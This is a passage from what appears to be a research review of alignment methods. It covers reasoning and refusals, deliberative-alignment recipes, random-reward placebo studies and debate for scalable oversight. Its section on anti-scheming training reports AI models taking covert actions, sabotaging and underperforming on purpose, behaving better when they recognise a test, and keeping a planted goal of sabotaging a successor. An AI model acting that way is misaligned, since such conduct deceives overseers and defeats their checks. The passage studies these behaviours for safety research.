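4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. For comparison, a constant split of 95 to 5 would give 0.19. The last 80% of the reasoning therefore rarely changed the outcome, although the first 20% still could have.

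Switching the reasoning off altogether also tests the first 20% of it. With 32 answers per prompt in each condition, the majority decision was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. Reasoning made the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models more willing to comply with both types, and made GPT-OSS more likely to refuse both. It changed how readily the models refused but did not make them better at telling the two types apart. Forcing them to reason past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

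The text of the reasoning often suggests more deliberation than takes place. Between 15% and 34% of reasoning traces switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Ri and colleagues generated 100 answers from just before and just after each switch, and found that 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the answer. The others nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text implied.

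This doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI's o-series. Mowshowitz notes that o1 did somewhat better on safety when it used more computing power at run time, which would be surprising if its reasoning never affected safety. The four open-weight models are small, with at most 20 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues do not say which of them had undergone deliberative alignment, though OpenAI has said it used the method for the GPT-OSS family. GPT-OSS was the only model that became stricter when it reasoned, as one might expect after training to look for rule violations. But it differs from the other three in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that the training made it stricter.

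### Reasoning as training data

Even if it adds little at run time, training on reasoning could still be why deliberative alignment works. A model that has learned to reproduce thousands of arguments about the rules may detect a violation while still processing the prompt. That would explain why the probe found the decision at the first token. To test this, researchers would have to train one model on reasoning and answers and another on the answers alone, then evaluate both with reasoning on and off.

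*R1-ACT* (2025) made part of that comparison in an add-one-in experiment on a reasoning model. Training on refusals without reasoning made the model much safer but hurt its ability to solve reasoning problems. Adding a short, structured safety assessment to the training examples preserved that ability and still gave large safety gains, but the model refused too many harmless requests. Adding 100 harmless examples greatly reduced these refusals. The reasoning in the data therefore helped preserve the model's problem-solving ability but was not needed for the safety gain.

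Ri and colleagues retested this recipe and several others on their harder prompts. Training with R1-ACT made three of the four models more likely to comply with harmful requests. STAR-1 was the recipe closest to the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. It trains models on 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies.

| Before → after STAR-1 training | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
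|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 39.2% | 21.2% → 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

Three models became stricter with every kind of request, and GPT-OSS became much more permissive. None of these models improved on both measures, although o1 reportedly did. GPT-OSS may have become more permissive because the new examples overwrote the safety training OpenAI had given it.

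STAR-1 leaves out the reinforcement learning stage and uses reasoning written by a different model, whereas OpenAI's model wrote its own examples. The source of the reasoning could matter a good deal. ThinkSafe, another recipe in the same study, trains each model on safety reasoning it has written itself. GPT-OSS complied with fewer harmful requests (18.8%) after ThinkSafe than after STAR-1, but refused more harmless ones (52.3%). The two recipes also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from these results whether the source of the reasoning made the difference.

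In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven reasoning models write training examples with the safety policies in view. They then used the examples to train six models without built-in reasoning, some of them larger than the teachers that wrote their examples. Larger teachers wrote safer examples, but their students were not reliably safer. Weak teachers also hurt their students' general performance. A student with 14 billion parameters lost about half its score on general tests when its teacher had 1.5 billion.

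The trained students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and found that, in many cases where a single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. They then picked the response for which the student's internal state least resembled that of the same model before safety training. This lowered the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. Picking a response at random, as a control, made almost no difference. After reinforcement learning, the selection rule still reduced successful attacks by 22% to 48%.

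The paper concludes that the unsafe responses come from the original model, whose habits survive the training. A simpler explanation is that the rule for selecting responses unlike the original model's may just be picking out refusals, since safety training teaches the student to refuse harmful requests after reasoning about them. The safety figures also need some caution because one classifier, Llama Guard, was used to filter the training examples, supply the reward and judge the final results. A student that had learned to produce responses Llama Guard rates as safe would look safe even where the classifier is wrong.

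### Anti-scheming training and the recognition of tests

Most of this evidence concerns refusals. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, applied deliberative alignment to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They measured covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives an abridged version of the specification. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert a human if it can't comply with the rules.

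The training used a narrow set of situations in which a model could gain by secretly breaking rules. The 26 test evaluations, with more than 180 environments, included sabotage, cheating on tasks and deliberate underperformance. Different researchers had built them independently of the training. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports the following changes.

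| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% → 0.4% | 8.7% → 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% → 4.5% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

The second row suggests another explanation for the improvement. The model may behave well only because it recognizes a test, in which case the improvement would disappear in ordinary use. To find out whether recognition affects behavior, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more frequent when they removed statements about being tested and rarer when they inserted such statements. Recognizing a test therefore reduces covert behavior, and the training made this recognition more common. The experiment also shows that the content of the reasoning can influence what a model does in long tasks with tools, even if it rarely changes a decision to refuse.

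Apollo Research and OpenAI say only that this could explain part of the improvement, but the published averages allow a rough estimate. For o3, covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, while explicit mentions of testing rose by 2.2. If every additional mention prevented a covert action that would otherwise have occurred, mentions would account for about 17% of the drop. If the additional mentions came in typical runs, where the risk of a covert action was 13%, they would account for only about 2%. For o4-mini, the same calculations give 55% and 5%. The true figure probably lies in between, since a model is more likely to suspect a test in situations that invite covert action.

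These estimates cover only what the models wrote down. A model could recognize a test without mentioning it, and the probe results show that information about a decision can be present before the visible reasoning starts. Silent recognition could therefore explain more of the drop, but the written reasoning is not enough to calculate how much.

Deception also fell on an internal OpenAI evaluation that resembles real ChatGPT traffic, from 31.4% to 14.2%. That is a drop of 55%, compared with 97% for o3 in the scheming tests. OpenAI says one possible reason for the smaller drop is that models recognize tests, but warns that the two evaluations use different methods. They also measure different things, since many of the chats involve a model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. Still, a drop of more than half in realistic conversations makes it unlikely that the training taught the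 models only to spot tests.

Recognition of testing can also rise without any anti-scheming training. Apollo Research found that the share of reasoning that mentioned testing grew from 2.0% to 20.6% during a separate reinforcement learning run aimed only at capabilities. Comparing a model before and after safety training therefore requires a control that receives the same amount of reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks, because some of the change may come from additional training of any kind.

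OpenAI credits the specification for the good results in unfamiliar situations, because the trained models quote its principles and apply them to new tasks. The drop in covert actions can't confirm this, since it combines the effects of the rules and of practice in the training situations. To separate the two, a control model could be trained on the same situations with a specification about something else. Citing the rules also doesn't guarantee following them. In some of the remaining failures, the model reasoned about the rules and then acted covertly anyway, while in others it never considered the specification.

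In a further experiment, the researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but more intensive testing still found cases where the model pursued it. In another experiment, they gave o4-mini more capabilities training after the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, and the model began to treat the principles slightly more like suggestions than strict rules.

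## Random rewards and the contribution of the base model

Some of the gain from an alignment method may come from abilities the base model already had, which almost any additional training would bring out. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers assigned rewards at random and still saw large gains.

### A reward without information

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most of the studies below use GRPO, which turns these rewards into advantages by comparing answers to the same problem:

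A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

A random reward gives each answer a 1 or a 0 by chance. This is a placebo control for RLVR because the model still samples its own answers to the same problems and is updated in the same way, but the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. If the model is usually right, most of the rewarded answers will be right, but so will most of the penalized ones, and on average the two effects cancel out.

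Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in such reward programs, give a formula for the loss of information. If the program accepts wrong answers at a rate p and rejects right ones at a rate q, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − p − q

For a coin toss, p and q are both 0.5, so J is 0 and the model should learn nothing.

### The coin toss on Qwen and on other models

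In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the gains after 300 training steps.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
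| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The remaining 7.7 points can be attributed to the information in the correct rewards. The coin toss is the only reward in the table that carries no information about the response. Rewarding boxed answers teaches the format the scoring program expects. The rewarded wrong answers were the model's own most common mistakes, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right value, so rewarding them could still reinforce mostly sound reasoning.

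The researchers repeated the experiment on eight other models. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models did not clearly improve with random rewards, though they did with every other reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO. The model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when none were flipped. It learned nothing when half were flipped, which makes J zero.

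### Writing code without running it

One explanation is that training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use a method it was already good at more often. Before this training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually rose to 95.6%.

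Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by encouraging code directly, without any training. When they made every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, but that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

They also tried discouraging code by withholding the reward from any answer that contained it. Rewarding boxed answers then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, so code can't be the whole explanation. Discouraging repetitive text also improved the model, and the researchers suspect that other habits contribute too.

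### Clipping as the source of the push

The effects of random rewards should cancel out, so the usefulness of a habit doesn't explain why such rewards would strengthen it. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping prevents the cancellation. GRPO takes clipping from PPO, with limits of 20% in either direction.

Suppose that random updates have carried a token past its upper limit. Rewarded answers no longer push its probability up, but penalized answers still push it down, so the average push is downward. Below the lower limit, the average push is upward. The limits for a common and a rare token look like this:

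| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the common token never reaches its upper limit, and clipping can only push it up. The rare token can cross either limit, and clipping pushes it down if its probability rises by just over 0.004. Over many updates, the model should therefore do more of what it already does often. This helps a model only when its common habit leads to right answers, as it does for Qwen2.5-Math.

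To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and they changed the batch sizes in two ways so that each batch of answers produced only one update, which leaves nothing to clip. Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping but gave no reliable improvement without it. Two facts weaken this evidence: the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, and some runs with clipping switched off still reached high scores. In the 2025 version of the paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of their 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

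*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result with the same model, training problems and main settings. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. The team also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Clipping could still matter, because most of the signal from random rewards is noise that cancels out over time, while a small bias in a constant direction adds up. But the conflicting runs are a serious problem for the clipping explanation. Since both teams saw large differences between runs without clipping, a few runs per condition may not be enough to decide between the two results.

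Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found evidence that the algorithm matters. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, two other reinforcement learning algorithms, but could rise or fall considerably under PPO and GRPO. In a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO favored options that were initially more likely, while the basic policy gradient method did not. This fits the idea that GRPO strengthens behavior that is already likely, whether or not clipping is the reason.

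### Test questions seen in pretraining

A model that has seen the test questions in pretraining might need only a little further training to recall the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for such contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

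| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of truncated MATH-500 problems, often without having seen what the problem asked for. It could not complete any problems from the newest tests, which were released after the model. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the older problems, but it doesn't show how much of the gain from random rewards came from memory.

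Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced little or no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's performance. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the earlier gains.

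However, this experiment changed the task and the reward as well as the novelty of the problems. It used long arithmetic calculations instead of competition problems, and its correct reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right value because exact matches were too rare. The AIME results of Shao and colleagues offer a closer comparison. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, which was partly contaminated. On AIME 2025, which was not contaminated, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. Contamination would produce this pattern, but each test has only 30 questions, and the newer one may simply be less familiar in style.

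In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As the model trained on rewards for wrong answers, it assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers, but its predictions of the full text, including the question, got worse. In Llama and OLMo, predictions of both the answers and the full text got worse. They also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original and traced the improvement mainly to layers 18 to 20.

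The findings about probabilities support the memory explanation better than the copying experiment does. Yan and colleagues treated every question that Qwen got wrong before training and right afterward as memorized. But Qwen could have improved on some of these questions because it wrote more code or used a better format, and copying the trained model's activations could also restore those right answers. Llama showed no comparable effect, but this training had not improved it, so there was little to restore.

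### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models are better able to benefit from random rewards. If n of a group's G answers are right, the total credit that the right answers should receive, and lose on average when rewards are random, is

n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers per problem, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a model that gets most answers right loses less than one that gets half right. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 answers are right, so Chen and colleagues add a second argument, that a strong model has fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. Even so, the loss equals all the useful credit that correct rewards would have provided, so the formula can explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm but not why they would improve it.

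In their experiments, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 improved with random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much. This shows the effect isn't limited to Qwen. The researchers also take the result as evidence against contamination, but they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and R1 showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, the test they used.

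Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new grade-school arithmetic problems to avoid leaked questions. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage that uses more selective and task-focused data. They sampled a set of responses from each checkpoint, trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards, and repeated this 16 times.

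| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later, mid-training checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from either set of responses. In each comparison, both checkpoints trained on the same responses, with the same answers rewarded by luck, so better responses can't explain the difference. The quality of the responses also mattered, especially for the later checkpoint. Switching to the later checkpoint's responses added 2.3 points to the earlier checkpoint's gain and 9.2 points to the later one's.

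The results varied widely around these averages. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. When the mid-training checkpoint instead wrote new responses during training, as in ordinary RLVR, it gained 26.8 points on average, but most of that came from four of the eight runs. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

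A further experiment suggests that what the models learn depends little on the particular problems. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a fixed format. With random rewards, one of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The 68.5% came from the best run, and identifying that run required the correct answers, so a developer should not expect the same gain. Mao and colleagues say the model may only be learning to produce its answers more reliably.

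### Starting scores that were too low

Some of the gain may come from poor measurements of the starting models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardized evaluations. In several cases, the trained model's score was lower than the starting model's score in a proper evaluation. They suggest that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without training.

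Shao and colleagues had themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. It scored 49.4% with its default prompt, between 55.8% and 63.2% with three other prompts, and 68.8% when they placed meaningless Latin filler text before the problem. Training with random rewards brought it to about 70.8%, just 2 points more than the filler text, while correct rewards brought it to about 78.5%. Answer format explains only part of the gain from the filler text, which increased the share of answers the scoring program could read by 5.2 points and accuracy by 19.4 points.

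Starting scores can also differ greatly between studies. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, while the study with flipped rewards started from 4.8% with the same model and test. A low starting score doesn't prove that a gain is an artifact, since better prompts might raise the trained model's score too. Researchers have to evaluate both the base model and the trained model with the better prompts to tell how much of the gain remains.

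### What the placebo result implies

These explanations can all be partly true. Random updates may strengthen a habit, and that habit may be writing code, recalling a known answer or following the expected format. Mao and colleagues' results show that random rewards can help without leaked questions, so contamination isn't necessary for the effect, though it may still account for much of the gain on MATH-500. Researchers still dispute how much of that gain comes from each source and what role clipping plays. A more decisive test would be to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards many times, with and without clipping, and evaluate it before and after on newly written competition problems with several prompts.

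Although random rewards improved one model family, correct rewards can still be much more effective on other models. In ordinary RLVR on Mao and colleagues' checkpoint from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards did better than random ones.

The placebo result shows that a large gain on Qwen2.5-Math is weak evidence for any particular reward. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on other models, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but usually failed to help other families. The length-only reward in *A Long Way to Go* had raised a similar doubt about learned reward models in RLHF.

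### The parallel claim about chat models

Two studies from 2023 made a similar argument about chat alignment. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65B Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The researchers proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it what style and format to use.

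Lin, Ravichander and colleagues went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* and did no training. They first compared base models with their aligned versions, token by token. For Llama 2 7B, the aligned model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token about 78% of the time, and many of the differences were stylistic, such as opening phrases and safety warnings. They then prompted base models with a general instruction and three fixed examples of good answers. When GPT-4 models judged the answers, the prompted base models matched or beat the official aligned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

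Both studies tested whether a small amount of guidance is enough for good chat answers. Neither used a placebo, since good examples contain a lot of information about how to answer. A careful prompt alone had closed only part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

Later studies found that the answer depends on what is measured. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Lin and colleagues' prompt on established chat benchmarks in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), and it generally did worse than instruction fine-tuning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. A handful of examples taught the models the style of an answer, but their scores in mathematics, coding and other tasks kept rising with more data, roughly following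 a power law. Raters who compare general chat answers could easily miss these improvements.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model beyond its best existing answers. On Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not, even with correct rewards, so how much training adds also depends on the model.

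## Debate before a judge: information, criticism and rebuttal

RLHF and RLAIF both need a judge who can tell a better answer from a worse one. That judge, whether a person or a model, may fail when the model being judged knows more. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to help. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The models train by playing this zero-sum game against each other. Multi-agent debate differs in having no judge, so the models settle on an answer themselves, usually by vote.

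The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honest arguments win and training rewards honesty. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge with limited time who checks answers alone can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge could handle PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with limited memory but any amount of time. Real debaters aren't perfect, so whether debate works has to be tested. In a first experiment, an image classifier saw only six pixels of a picture, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents debated to convince it.

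### The components and their baselines

Debate could help a judge by revealing evidence the judge has no access to and by presenting a case for each answer. One debater can act as an independent critic of the other's answer, and over several rounds each can rebut the other. Training models to win debates may also change how they argue.

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer before the judge. In the assigned version, the researchers choose the answer, and half the time they choose the wrong one. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the model argues for the answer it considers right. In double consultancy, the judge sees two one-sided arguments together, written by models that never saw each other's text. Researchers also have the judge answer without help.

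| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Consultancy and no assistance | Hearing one argument, with any evidence it contains |
| Double and single consultancy | Seeing a case for each answer |
| Debate and double consultancy | Debaters reading and answering each other |
| Answer with one critique and answer alone | An independent critic |
| Full debate and opening statements only | Rebuttal |
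| Debaters before and after training | Training to win |

### When the judge cannot read the source

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people in every role, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story, and a judge who had not read it chose between two answers to a hard question about it. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer.

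Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and showed judges only 61% as much of the story. The choice of passages probably mattered more than the amount. In 52% of the judges' errors under consultancy, the consultant had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for the format to matter.

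Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage for debate on the same dataset, using AI debaters. For each argument, they sampled 16 versions from GPT-4-Turbo and kept the one another model rated most persuasive. They limited debates and consultancies to the same total length.

| Judge | No assistance | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
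|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about 60% of what the AI judge lost by not reading it.

The judge's access to genuine quotations explains much of this gain. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, the AI judge became less accurate under both protocols, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they removed the arguments and left only quotations, accuracy rose well above that of the normal debate, so the arguments had helped the wrong side more than the right one.

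GPT-4-Turbo judged debates about equally well however many rounds they had, up to six, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. Letting human judges ask questions between rounds made no difference to their accuracy.

### When the judge sees everything

Hiding the source from the judge is a convenient way to simulate an overseer who knows less than the model, but future overseers may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic, science and image understanding where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strength judged.

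Debate beat assigned consultancy in every type of task. Its advantage over no assistance depended on whether the judge lacked information. On the three tasks with an article the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better when they could read the article.

On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. They conclude that debate gives a weak judge little or no benefit over answering alone when nothing is hidden. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant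 effect.

### Both sides without rebuttal

Debate gives the judge a second argument and lets the debaters answer each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated these effects in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used QuALITY again, with the story hidden from the judge, and trained versions of Llama 3 8B to argue, with a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of the arguers' training.

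| What the judge evaluates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One argument for an assigned answer | 68% |
| An argument for each answer, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
| Both arguments together, written independently | 75% |
| A two-round debate | 77% |

Debate scored 9 points higher than single consultancy, and double consultancy (the third row) scored 7 points higher. The remaining 2 points can't be attributed to rebuttal alone, because the consultants had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent and the debaters had trained against one, so their arguments may have differed in quality. In a separate test, judges were as accurate after one round, when no rebuttal was possible, as after two. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the models' rebuttals were poor or the judge failed to benefit from them.

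### A critic for code and logic puzzles

The most detailed component study is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In its experiments, nothing is hidden from the judge, a weaker model, and nobody has to defend an assigned answer. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, played by the same model as the proposer, decides whether to agree with it. After both make two rounds of speeches, the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

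The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution if it matched the target grid exactly.

The main measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Accuracy alone can be misleading here because Qwen3.5-122B solves about 74% of the programming problems. A judge that approved every solution would be 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 42%.

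| Debater and judge | Task | Judge's errors, consultancy → debate | Full debate: gain in macro-F1 | Critic's opening only: gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 19.5% → 12.1% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 19.2% → 8.3% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 30.3% → 19.3% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 18.1% → 16.9% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
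| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 23.6% → 22.4% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Gains are in percentage points, measured for full debate against full consultancy and for the critic's opening against the bare solution. Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the last two, where the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points. The gains for Gemini and Opus are also imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for Opus runs from 6 to 26 points.

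Removing the rebuttals did not measurably worsen the judge's performance. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 was 83.3% with rebuttals and 84.6% without. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For Opus, dropping them cut the cost of the puzzle experiment from $184 to $91. Most of the benefit at judging time therefore comes from letting the judge read one independent critique alongside the solution.

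The critic mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it wrongly rejected a correct one in 21.0% of cases and wrongly accepted an incorrect one in 16.0%. Adding the proposer's defense helped it recognize correct solutions, lowering wrongful rejections to 2.5%, but also made incorrect ones more convincing, raising wrongful acceptances to 27.7%. In the full debate, which added the critic, wrongful acceptances fell to 18.5% and wrongful rejections stayed rare.

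More advocacy did not have the same effect. In a preliminary test on code, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant who wrote and defended its own solution. Macro-F1 did not change significantly for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one. The setup differs from the double consultancy of Arnesen and colleagues, where the two consultants always defended opposite answers.

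### When the critic helps

Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the others. First, the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was when shown only the solution. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

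Second, the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a sample of the transcripts and label whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, judges had done so for at least 88% of correct verdicts under consultancy and at least 91% in debate. For gpt-oss the rate fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% in debate, and for the smaller Qwen pairing from 67% to 53%. No human checked these labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by small labeling errors.

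In one transcript, the larger Qwen critic argued that a solution to a programming problem accepted impossible inputs. The judge worked through the reasoning and found the error by building a test case that neither debater had mentioned. In another, the gpt-oss critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge wrongly replied that the code had a special rule for zero and approved it.

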